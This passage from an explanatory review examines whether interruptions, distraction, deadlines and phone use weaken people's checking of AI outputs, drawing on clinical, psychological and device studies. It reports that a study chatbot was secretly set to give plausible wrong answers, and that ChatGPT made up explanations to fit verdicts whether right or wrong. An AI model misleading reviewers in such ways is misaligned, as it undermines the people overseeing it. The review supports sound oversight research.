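A simulation of a chemotherapy unit in Toronto comes closer to that kind of comparison, and its results are much less reassuring. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues, 2014), 18 nurses checked medicines against orders, labels and patients' armbands while actors played colleagues, patients and relatives. The researchers planted errors for the nurses to find. Each nurse did every kind of check with and without interruptions.

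| Planted error | Interruptions during the check | Nurses who missed it, uninterrupted | Nurses who missed it, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine name | 3 | 3 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Wrong dose | 4 | 4 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Too little medicine in a syringe | 1 | 9 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Wrong volume set on a pump | 2 | 10 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Wrong patient | 2 | 7 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

Only the two volume checks changed significantly. The catch rate fell from 50% to 11% for the syringe and from 44% to 6% for the pump. With only 18 nurses, the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but both would remain significant after correcting for all seven tasks in the experiment, which also included giving medicines.

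The number of interruptions doesn't explain the pattern, since four interruptions did not harm the dose check, while a single request from a relative accompanied the large fall for the syringe. Prakash and colleagues suggest that nurses may be more vigilant about names and doses than about other details. In earlier observations, they had also found that nurses rarely followed a standard order when verifying medicines and often left out some checks after an interruption, which fits the UNRAVEL results. A nurse who has no fixed sequence and no visible record of what she has checked has little to remind her that she still has to check the volume, and she is more likely to remember the checks she considers most important.

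The doctor's draft poses the same difficulty, because its sentences look the same whether or not she has compared them with the record. In the prescribing system, by contrast, the student could see from a partly completed order what remained to be done. This difference may explain why the nurses' checks suffered and the students' apparently did not, though no one has tested it by changing only the display. The simulated ward was also noisier and busier, with alarms and conversations that could distract a nurse after she had resumed her check, so divided attention may have caused some of the harm to the nurses' checks.

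### Interruptions in a real emergency department

Simulations can't show how often interruptions lead to errors in ordinary work. In 2014, observers at a teaching hospital in Sydney shadowed 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours, recording their tasks and interruptions. A pharmacist who had not seen those records then examined the 239 medication orders that 28 of the physicians had written. The orders contained 208 errors, of which 181 were legal or procedural, such as a missing unit, and 27 were clinical, such as the wrong drug for the patient's condition.

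When an interruption occurred during prescribing, the rate of clinical errors was 2.82 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 6.49). The interval is wide because there were few clinical errors. Interruptions had no clear effect on legal and procedural errors, with a rate ratio of 1.08 (0.77 to 1.51). When prescribers did two things at once, they made 1.86 times as many legal and procedural errors (1.35 to 2.56), but their rate of clinical errors was not significantly different.

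The interruptions were not assigned at random, so the data can't establish that interruptions disrupt judgement or that multitasking makes people careless with routine details. A complicated patient gives a physician more chances to choose the wrong drug, and also gives nurses and relatives more reason to ask questions. A difficult prescription takes longer to write, so it is more likely to be interrupted even if interruptions arrive at a constant rate. The researchers considered the physicians' seniority, age, sleep and working memory, as well as the patient's age and the department's workload, but none of these fully measures how difficult a particular prescription was.

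The physicians were also writing prescriptions on paper, not checking a machine's suggestions. The results show that interruptions and serious mistakes occur together in real work, but the rate ratio should not be used to predict how many AI errors an interrupted reviewer will miss. Other evidence from emergency departments is limited. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review, found several studies that linked interruptions to higher workload and delays, but only one that reported an association with higher error rates.

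### Which interruptions do most harm

Li and colleagues reviewed 63 experiments and identified 12 variables that influence the effects of an interruption. Timing is among the best supported. Interruptions in the middle of a task were consistently more disruptive than those between tasks, when people have less to keep in mind. For the doctor, the worst time is after she has read the medication list but before she has found the matching sentence in the draft. People also do better when they can choose when to respond. Experienced secretaries, for example, finish what they set out to do before dealing with an interruption.

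A suspended goal has more time to fade during a long interruption, but the UNRAVEL results show that a short one isn't necessarily safe. Long interruptions are also riskier when the work being checked keeps changing. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) studied 22 people supervising a simulated ship that held its position automatically. An aid that pointed out changes helped them regain their understanding of the situation after an interruption, but increased their workload when they hadn't been interrupted. Unlike a drafted reply, an AI agent may have carried out a dozen more steps by the time its supervisor returns, so the supervisor has to work out what has happened as well as remember what they were checking.

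The effects of an interruption's similarity and complexity are less clear. In the memory-for-goals model, an interruption similar to the original task does more damage because the two tasks' goals are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues found support for this, but also some studies that showed no effect or the opposite one. Zahabi, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Interruption Similarity and Complexity on Assembly Operation Performance*, likewise describe earlier findings on both features as contradictory. The findings probably disagree partly because researchers use different tasks and have no agreed measure of an interruption's complexity.

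In a recent experiment, *Influence of Interruptions on the Diagnosis Task Performance*, Pan, Yang and colleagues interrupted people who were diagnosing faults in a simulated nuclear power plant. The participants had to look up a reading, respond to audio or confirm an alarm, and each kind of request had a simple and a complex version. For all three kinds, complex interruptions led to fewer correct diagnoses, slower recovery and higher workload. Interruptions that resembled the diagnosis task slowed people down but did not make them less accurate.

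These findings suggest that a demanding interruption is more likely to cause errors, while one that is similar to the task may only slow the person down. They come from comparing complex interruptions with simple ones, so they don't show how much harm a simple one does compared with none. Pan and colleagues caution that their results need confirmation with licensed operators in realistic control rooms. If the pattern holds for reviewing AI outputs, a colleague who asks the doctor to work out a dose will do more harm to the check than one who asks where the printer paper is, even if both questions take a minute.

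Sometimes the check is itself the interruption, as when an AI agent asks for approval while a person is doing something else. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians had to stop listening to a student's account of a patient to check an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a heart attack. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, switching tasks was not associated with how accurately the physicians read the ECGs. But an ECG presents much of the evidence on a single sheet, whereas someone approving an agent's command may first need to recall what the agent was doing and why.

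## Do people accept more false text when loaded or hurried?

The doctor might read the whole draft without interruption but give it only part of her attention, because she is listening to a conference call or her next meeting is about to start. According to one well-known theory, people believe whatever they understand until they make the effort to reject it, so she would be more likely to believe the draft's false sentence when distracted or rushed. Later experiments support the theory less well than its fame suggests. In newer experiments with AI advice, people under a deadline often perform worse, but it is less clear that they defer to the AI more.

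### Believing first and rejecting later

René Descartes held that people can understand a claim without yet accepting or rejecting it. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding a claim involves believing it, and that people can reject it only afterwards. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, sided with Spinoza and tested a consequence of his view. If rejecting a claim takes effort and believing it does not, people kept busy while reading should believe things they would otherwise have rejected.

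In the first experiment, participants acted as trial judges and read aloud two crime reports that crawled across a screen. They knew that sentences in black were true and sentences in red were false. The false sentences made the crime sound worse in one report and less serious in the other. Half the participants also had to watch a stream of digits below the text and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years for each criminal.

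*Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an online essay about this research, gives the average terms. Undistracted participants recommended 7.03 years when the false sentences made the crime sound worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted participants recommended 5.83 years when the false sentences excused the crime and nearly twice that when they made it sound worse. The distracted participants also misremembered more of the false sentences as true, but they remembered the true ones as accurately as the undistracted participants did. In another of the three experiments, participants who read under time pressure also used false information about a college student in their judgements.

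These participants had an easier job than the doctor reviewing an AI draft, because the colour of the text told them what was false, while she has to find errors using the patient's record. The theory therefore applies most directly after she has found an error and has to remember it until she corrects it. Someone who forgets a correction printed in red might well do worse with unmarked errors, but these experiments did not test that.

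### Objections and failed replications

Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the crime-report experiment in French. In the first version, 74 students listened to reports in which one speaker told the truth and another told falsehoods, and half the students also had to count forms of the verb *avoir*. In the second, 43 students read the reports from a screen, almost exactly as in 1993. In both versions, the false statements influenced the students' judgements of the criminals, but the extra task did not significantly increase that influence.

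The counting task was demanding enough to make students worse at recognising true, false and new statements, but it did not make them especially likely to mistake false statements for true ones. In this version, the false statements shifted judgements by 0.48 standard deviations with the second task and 0.57 without it. In the reading version, the shifts were 1.35 with a second task and 1.00 without. The difference in the reading version is in the direction Gilbert and colleagues would predict, and with only 43 students the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Together, the two versions are good evidence against an effect as large as the original one.

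The undistracted students were influenced too, which should worry a reviewer more. They knew which statements were false, yet those statements still affected how severely they judged the criminals, so removing distractions would not have solved the problem. Pantazi and colleagues also found that people were less likely to take false statements as true when the statements came as a list rather than a story. AI drafts usually come as connected prose, like the stories.

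Other researchers have found that the effect depends on what the false statement is about. In the original 1990 experiment, by Gilbert, Krull and Malone, students read made-up translations from Hopi, such as "a monishna is a star", and then learned whether each was true. Distracting them at that moment cut their later success at identifying the false statements from 55% to 35%, but did not reduce their success with the true ones. *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2019) describes several attempts to repeat this with different material.

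Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used short descriptions of people and found the original pattern only for descriptions that are uninformative when false. If it is false that someone walks barefoot to work, you learn almost nothing about them, but if it is false that someone is liberal, you may conclude that they are conservative. Hasson and colleagues suggest that people remember this conclusion instead of the original claim with a "false" label attached. On this account, the doctor should find it fairly easy to remember that her patient has stopped taking the tablet. A wrong dose would be harder, because she can know that 40 milligrams is wrong without knowing the right dose.

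The pattern also depends on background knowledge and plausibility. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found it for claims that participants knew little about, such as that toothpaste contains sulphur, but not for claims they could easily judge, such as that soft soap is edible. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims that varied in plausibility. People mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. These limits give reviewers little protection, because the AI errors that are hardest to catch are plausible ones about things the reviewer doesn't know.

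Another objection is that the distracted participants may not have believed the false statements. Someone who has forgotten whether a statement was true but has to choose may reasonably guess "true", because most of what people tell each other is true. When Street and Kingstone (2016) let participants answer "unsure", distraction no longer made them more likely to answer "true". A reviewer who can't remember whether a sentence passed her check has to make the same guess if the screen offers only "approve" and "reject". An "unsure" button might help, though people may not use it much when an AI has already given an answer. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice sharply reduced how often people suspended judgement.

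Nadarevic and Erdfelder used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. In one experiment, 65 students tried to remember whether trivia statements were labeled true, false or uncertain, while half of them also had to respond to pictures of a mother or little brother interrupting them. The extra task impaired memory for both "true" and "false" labels. With the Hopi statements, it impaired memory only for "true" labels. Under the accept-first theory, people need to label only false statements, so distraction should have left memory for the true ones intact.

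*Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* names several philosophers who still accept the theory, partly because of experiments like the 1993 one. But its distinctive prediction, that load selectively increases belief in falsehoods, holds only for some kinds of statement and some ways of asking. There is better evidence that false statements influence people even when they are not busy, and that a second task makes people worse at remembering what they have learned about a statement's truth. If the doctor checks a long draft during a conference call, she may forget her verdicts on the correct sentences as well as on the wrong one.

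### A chatbot that is secretly wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. As in real AI output, nothing marked the errors.

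In Study 1, which had 359 participants and no time limit, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

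The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of by themselves, and some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes people who didn't open the chatbot.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Study 2 added a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for 228 of its 485 participants. The other 257 had as long as they wanted. The 30 seconds included any time spent typing a question to the chatbot and reading its reply, and Shaw and Nave counted a timeout as a wrong answer. For one randomly chosen puzzle, the chatbot was unavailable. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved. "Frequent users" are the 315 participants who opened the chatbot at least twice.

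| Situation | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, chatbot unavailable | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The deadline made people worse at the puzzles in all three situations. Scores also fell among the 170 participants who opened the chatbot once or never, from 51.5% to 34.0%. This is what we would expect if 30 seconds is often too short to work out the answer.

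The deadline does not appear to have made people readier to defer to the chatbot, since they neither consulted it more nor followed it more often. Participants opened it for 49.9% of puzzles with the deadline and 53.9% without. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the deadline and 74.6% without. They followed correct advice 67.4% of the time with the deadline and 80.3% without.

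People followed wrong advice about as often as before, but their accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. This is because rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. A participant who distrusts the chatbot with ten seconds left may type a different wrong answer or run out of time, and either counts as an error even though she has not accepted the advice. The accuracy figures also include puzzles that frequent users attempted without opening the chatbot, which may account for some of the decline.

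For oversight, a reviewer who rejects a wrong output has caught the error, even if someone else has to write the correct version. By that standard, participants who consulted the chatbot caught 25.4% of its wrong answers without a deadline and 27.7% with one. If we count rejections of its correct answers as false alarms, we can also calculate sensitivity (d') and the decision criterion (c). The table includes Study 3, which offered some participants pay and feedback.

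| Condition | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected correct answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

These calculations are rough because they pool different people, cover only the puzzles for which participants chose to consult the chatbot, and may count some timeouts under the deadline as rejections. But the criterion in Study 2 moved in the opposite direction from what greater deference would produce. Sensitivity was close to zero even without a deadline, so the deadline could hardly reduce it. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the deadline changed how well people distinguished good advice from bad (p = 0.10).

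Shaw and Nave's combined analysis of all three studies seems to contradict this, because it found that time pressure increased cognitive surrender (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). But this ratio compares following a wrong answer with rejecting it *and solving the puzzle*. It can rise because people follow wrong answers more often or because fewer of those who reject them find the right one.

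Shaw and Nave's percentages show which mattered more. Under time pressure, people who had received a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than otherwise. They rejected it without solving the puzzle 13.8% of the time, about 8 points more. That implies that they followed the wrong answer about 80% of the time, up from roughly 76%. The odds therefore rose from about 76 to 18 to about 80 to 6, which is roughly a threefold increase, and nearly all of it comes from the drop in correct solutions. (The 80% is higher than the 72.3% in Study 2, possibly because the two analyses treat timeouts differently.)

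In Study 2, people in a hurry got fewer answers right, with or without AI help. The study did not show that they trusted AI more, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a small increase in deference, such as four points.

### Pay, feedback and confidence

In Study 3, 450 people did the puzzles online without a deadline. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious. Sensitivity roughly quadrupled, as the table above shows.

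Frequent users with pay and feedback still followed the wrong answer more than half the time. They solved 40.6% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, while participants with the same pay and feedback but no chatbot solved 64.2%. Because the same people received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback may account for much of the improvement, since it gave participants a chance to learn that the chatbot was often wrong.

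Experiments that varied the stakes have had mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, monetary stakes made people more likely to override AI advice and more accurate when they had it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), higher stakes made no significant difference to how appropriately people relied on an AI, and participants tended to defer to it more when it was wrong. Telling reviewers that an output is important may therefore not be enough to make them check it well.

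The chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, participants with access to it averaged 77.0 out of 100 in confidence, compared with 65.3 for those without it, although it was set to be wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they faced more wrong answers. In Study 3, where participants rated every answer separately, average confidence was 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it. A rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds that the participant's answer was correct, but average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

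Unlike most reviewing work, these puzzles contain everything a person needs to find the answer. Shaw and Nave also restricted their online participants to desktop and laptop computers, so the results don't cover people on phones.

### Deadlines on other judgements

In Haduong and Smith (2024), *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They first judged each review alone, then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and could change their answer. A correct final answer earned a 50-cent bonus, but for some reviews only if it came within 30 seconds. One group saw just the AI's verdict, another also saw the words that had influenced it, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

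Haduong and Smith measured how often people used correct advice to fix an initial mistake, and how often they kept a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it. Someone who became more deferential would do better on the first measure and worse on the second. People given ChatGPT's explanations did significantly worse on both when they had a deadline. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, which is closer to Carla's problem than to Ben's in the earlier example. They also used only about 20 of the 30 seconds allowed per review, so the timer may have rushed them more than the limit required.

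The evidence against deference is less clear when Haduong and Smith analyse all the conditions together. In that analysis, pressure had no clear effect on people's use of correct advice, but it was associated with abandoning correct judgements more often. The task also gave people little to check. Human accuracy on these reviews is about 55%, barely better than guessing, and ChatGPT made up explanations to fit the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Reviewers who can look up the truth are better protected against a persuasive explanation, if they have time to do so.

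The clearest sign that time pressure makes people rely more on AI comes from experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight the experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it.

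However, the experts abandoned correct judgements about as often with the countdown as without it. Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. Experts gave up a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. When they did so under the countdown, their final estimates were further from the truth. The 560 cases include many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the 7% is not the share of AI errors that the experts missed.

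Relying on the AI may have been sensible on average. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. They were therefore more accurate with the AI under the countdown than alone without it, although some of the improvement may be due to practice because the AI round always came second. People whose judgement gets worse under pressure have a reason to give more weight to advice, but errors in the advice then do more damage.

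Rosbach and colleagues cite some earlier studies in which time limits made people rely more on automation and others in which they made people rely less on it. The effort it takes to get the advice may explain the difference. Shaw and Nave's participants had to stop and ask the chatbot, which used up some of their 30 seconds. The pathologists had the AI's estimate in front of them, so moving towards it took no extra time. The doctor is in the pathologists' position, because the draft is already on her screen.

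In a smaller experiment, Voorter (2026, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*) had 71 people, mostly young women studying psychology, play a game in which they decided whether to trust another player. A timer did not change how often they followed advice, whether it supposedly came from ChatGPT or from another person. This is weak evidence, because the timed part always came second and the experiment did not test whether people could recognise bad advice.

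More time does not guarantee better checking either. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who deliberated for longer were more likely to stick to their own judgement when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject its advice when it was right. The extra time may have made them more willing to reject the AI's advice without making them better at spotting errors. People also chose how long to spend, so they may have taken longer over cases where they already disagreed with the AI.

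A deadline is also different from a second task, so the deadline experiments don't show how well the doctor would check a draft during a conference call. In the crime-report experiments, people did have a second task while they read, but they were told which statements were false. *Too Distracted to Think Straight?* (Glinkowski, 2026) varied the load during judgements of AI-generated statements, but its participants were AI personas prompted to act as young adults, so the results are not evidence about people.

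## Do people check less well on a phone?

The doctor can face interruptions and time pressure as easily at a desk as on her phone, but the phone adds other difficulties, which usually occur together. The screen is small, she has to switch between the draft and the record, and she taps and swipes instead of using a mouse and keyboard. She may be used to scrolling quickly past whatever the phone shows her. She can also use it in a corridor or on a train, where other things compete for her attention.

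Experimenters can separate most of the differences between phones and computers. If they show the same narrow page on both, the main differences left are touch and whatever people associate with each device. They can also show a desktop page on a phone, so *Do consumers make less accurate decisions when they use mobiles?* treats device and display as two independent variables. They can put the evidence next to the draft or in another app, and they can choose where people do the task. Habits such as quick scrolling are harder to isolate, because they form over years and researchers can't assign them. Researchers can only measure people's habits and see whether the device affects heavy phone users differently.

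### Phones, or the people who choose them?

*Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow* tested whether people think less carefully simply because they are using a phone. Students in a German-speaking country answered 18 questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. One asked how many of each animal Moses put on the ark. Many people answer "two", but the answer is none, because it was Noah who had the ark. Answering a question like this is more like checking a draft than solving most puzzles is, because the reader has to notice a false detail in a sentence that sounds right.

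The researchers ran the test in three ways.

| How students came to use the device | Students | Correct on a phone | Correct on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They chose it | 342 | 52.7% | 60.4% |
| Researchers assigned it at random | 171 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Each student used both | 310 | 59.2% | 59.5% |

Phone users did worse only when they had chosen the phone, and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for gender and how much students said they relied on intuition. The most likely explanation is that students who were already more inclined to go with their first answer tended to choose the phone. The experiment in which students used both devices was fairly precise. A rough calculation from its test statistic puts the true gap within about three percentage points in either direction.

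These results are good evidence that touchscreens and people's associations with phones do little harm by themselves. But we can't conclude that the doctor can check a draft as well on her phone as at her desk, because the researchers deliberately removed the other difficulties she would face on her phone. The questions fitted on one screen and had the same narrow layout on both devices. Nobody had to look anything up, and the researchers excluded the few students in the first two experiments who had answered on a bus or train or while walking.

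Self-selection also complicates the study that comes closest to comparing devices on AI outputs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people to judge whether portraits were photographs or AI-generated. People were right 85.2% of the time on average, and those on computers did 3.65 percentage points better than those on phones. But participants chose their own device, and the 3.65-point gap isn't adjusted for age. Relatively few computer users were over 40, and accuracy fell with age on both devices.

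Age does not explain everything, though. Accuracy fell by 0.61 points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers, so a 40-year age difference corresponds to a gap of about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers. Older people may find fine detail harder to see on a small screen, or the older people who use computers may be unusually familiar with technology. Among phone users, those who said they had looked at texture were about four points more accurate, which fits the idea that detail matters. But spotting an artificial face is different from finding a false sentence about a tablet, because all the evidence is in the picture and a phone user does not have to leave it to check.

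### Scrolling and looking things up

Small screens hurt comprehension more when the text doesn't fit on them. *Decoding digital reading* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2026) combined 56 studies of reading comprehension on paper, tablets, e-readers, computers and smartphones. Paper ranked first and smartphones last. When people had to scroll, they understood the text better on paper than on digital devices, by 0.35 to 0.48 standard deviations. Without scrolling, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.12 and was not reliable. This may be because readers partly remember a passage by its position on the page, which scrolling keeps changing.

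These figures compare each device with paper, so they don't directly measure the effect of moving from a computer to a phone. If all the digital devices fall between 0.35 and 0.48 when people scroll, any two of them differ by at most about 0.13, which is a small effect. In *Reading on a smartphone affects sigh generation, brain activity, and comprehension*, Honma, Masaoka and colleagues (2022) likewise found that 34 people understood less on a smartphone than on paper, but that doesn't show how they would have done on a computer. A phone also makes people scroll through texts that would fit on a larger screen, and this may do more harm than the difference between scrolling on one device and scrolling on another.

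The doctor's draft is only a few paragraphs long, and she may understand it well. Her bigger problem is that the medication list she needs to check it against is somewhere else. *Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow* reviews 79 studies of device differences, and many of them suggest that phone users look for less information. They switch windows less often, click on fewer related links when reading news, and do worse at finding quiz answers online. Many of the studies let people choose their device, so some of these differences may again come from who chooses a phone rather than from the phone itself. Of 63 research articles, the review found only three that reported both self-selected and randomly assigned devices.

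Experiments on news and advertising have found similar effects. *News Attention in a Mobile Era* (Dunaway, Searles and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments that tracked people's eyes. According to a summary by NewsLab, a site about journalism research, tablet users were less likely than computer users to look at links to news stories, and spent less time looking at them. If people also overlook source links in AI answers, they won't follow them to check the sources. In *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era*, US adults tried to recognise advertisements disguised as news. More motivated people recognised more of them, but motivation did not make up for the extra effort of using a mobile device. Even a motivated reviewer may therefore check less well on a phone.

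The difficulty of the task may also matter. *Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow* describes an experiment by Tzur and Fink in which people did better on computers than on phones only when the task put a high load on them because it was hard or wordy. If checking works the same way, the doctor could confirm a date as well on her phone as at her desk, but would do worse on her phone at comparing eight medicines with a patient's test results. Tzur and Fink did not give people a second task, so their experiment doesn't show whether a conference call would have the same effect as a wordy question.

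### Faster reading and fewer clicks

Mengqi Liao, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues ran two experiments in which people used their own phones or computers in their usual surroundings, with notifications and other distractions. Elon University, where one of the researchers works, gives the article's title as *Less vigilant in the mobile era?* The realistic setting makes the results relevant to someone checking a draft between meetings. But it also means the experiments compare whole situations, so they can't show which part of phone use made the difference.

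In the first experiment, 116 online workers looked at ordinary emails, spam and misleading pictures, such as a sign that seems to offer free beer but offers free wifi and cold beer. New Atlas, a technology news site, reports that the researchers assigned the devices at random. Phone users went through the material faster, but the researchers found few other differences.

The second experiment used false news items and phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away information. The researchers asked 241 students to use a phone or a computer, timed them, and recorded whether they clicked the links. Phone users spent less time on the false news and said they had paid less attention to it, but they did not find it significantly more credible. They spent less time on the phishing emails too, but were no less suspicious of them overall. Computer users were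 more likely to click the malicious links, which the researchers had not expected.

*Slow the Scroll*, a Penn State news story republished by the Association of American Universities, says that habitual phone users are more likely to fall for misinformation on their phones. New Atlas reports weaker results. Heavy phone users were less suspicious of phishing emails, especially when reading them on a phone, but habit did not significantly change how people handled the false news. Neither account gives the size of any effect.

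Spending less time on a text is not a reliable sign of worse checking. In *Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow*, students who used both devices gave tempting wrong answers about four seconds faster on the phone (39 seconds against 43), but they did not give more of them. The difference in speed was not statistically significant in a simple comparison of the averages.

In *The Illusion of Truth*, Figl, Ernst and colleagues (2025) assigned 68 people in a laboratory to read news posts on a phone or a computer and tracked their eyes. Contrary to expectations, people paid more attention to the posts on phones. The laboratory may explain the difference from Liao's results, because participants had no notifications to answer and didn't need to be anywhere else. A post also fills more of a phone's screen, which leaves less around it to look at. But paying more attention to a post doesn't mean checking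 it against another source.

### Are phone users more careful?

Ilany-Tzur and Fink explain the clicks differently in *Device and risk-avoidance behavior in the context of cybersecurity phishing attacks*. They argue that people find it harder to judge a risk on a phone, so they play safe. In an experiment, they randomly assigned 257 online workers to a phone or a computer, and their website checked that each person was using the right one. Participants labelled 12 pictures, and then a pop-up unrelated to the task asked them to click a link. The link's address had looked either fairly safe or fairly risky to people in an earlier test.

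For the safer-looking links, the odds of avoiding the click were 2.67 times as high on a phone as on a computer. If 60% of computer users avoided a link, for example, this ratio would mean that 80% of phone users did. For the riskier-looking links, the odds were almost the same on both devices (a ratio of about 1.07). In a second experiment with 256 people, the ratios were 4.43 for safer-looking links and about 2.0 for riskier-looking ones, though the 2.0 could easily be due to chance.

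In signal detection terms, the results suggest that phone users had a lower threshold for objecting, but not that they were better at telling good links from bad ones. In the first experiment, people did not avoid the riskier-looking links significantly more often than the safer-looking ones on either device.

A simpler explanation is that following a link is more trouble on a phone. Liao and colleagues suggest something similar, since a link on a computer opens in a new tab while a phone user may have to switch apps. Ilany-Tzur and Fink reject this explanation because phone and computer users differed only on the safer-looking links. But the evidence for that pattern is weak. The gap between phone and computer users was not significantly different for the two kinds of link in either experiment at the 5% threshold, and pooling the experiments gives a p-value of about 0.05. Phone users may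 therefore have been less willing to click on either kind of link.

They also point to records of about half a million web requests from 30 homes, in which the odds that a request went to a safe address were about four times as high for phones as for computers. A general reluctance to click doesn't easily explain this, because the comparison depends on which addresses people visited, not how many. But people chose their own devices and probably used them for different things. Someone who reads messages on a phone and downloads software on a computer will meet more unsafe addresses on the computer, even if they are equally careful on both.

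The two explanations lead to different predictions for AI outputs. If phones make people cautious, the doctor should be more willing to reject a draft on her phone, and she may catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. If phones make people avoid extra steps, she should do whatever takes the least effort. That is safe with a phishing email, which she can simply ignore, but the easiest thing to do with the draft is to press "Send". She would then avoid opening the medication list for the same reason she avoids opening a malicious link.

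The second prediction seems more likely to hold for drafts and for AI agents that ask permission with a single button. It fits the evidence that phone users look up less, and it doesn't require people to become warier of everything they see on a phone. It also makes the findings easier to reconcile, because people can read faster on a phone, click on fewer bad links and believe false news no more than usual, and still be less likely to compare an AI's claim with a source.

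### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to phones or computers and then had them check AI outputs against other evidence. Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments don't show whether people check less well on a phone, because their online participants could not use phones.

An experiment on this question could borrow from *Catch Me if You Search (2025)*, in which each participant rated the accuracy of nine answers from language models. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor error and three contained a major error. The researchers rotated the versions so that different people saw the same question with a correct answer, a minor error or a major error. This prevented an unusually hard question from making one kind of error look harder to catch than the other.

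To test whether people check less well on a phone, an experimenter could give reviewers 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Six of the replies would each contain one error that reviewers could find only by checking the patient's record. The experimenter would need to vary each aspect of phone use separately.

| Compare | With | To isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, draft and record side by side | Computer, phone-sized window showing one at a time | Small display and switching together |
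| Computer, phone-sized window showing one at a time | Phone, same layout | Touch and the habits people bring to phones |
| Phone, draft and record one at a time | Phone, relevant entry from the record below the draft | Switching |
| Phone in a quiet room | Phone in a busy café | Surroundings |

For both correct and wrong drafts, the software should record whether reviewers opened the right entry, how long they spent on it and what they did next. The effort explanation could be tested by letting reviewers reject half the drafts with one tap but requiring them to type a correction for the other half. If that explanation is right, using a phone should worsen checking more when reviewers have to type.

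The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 60% of errors on a computer, detecting a drop to 50% with 80% power takes about 385 independent judgements of wrong drafts in each group. Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. If each reviewer judges six wrong drafts, and those six judgements give about as much information as three from different people, each group needs about 130 reviewers, or 650 in total for the five situations in the table. Detecting a five-point drop would take about four times as many reviewers.

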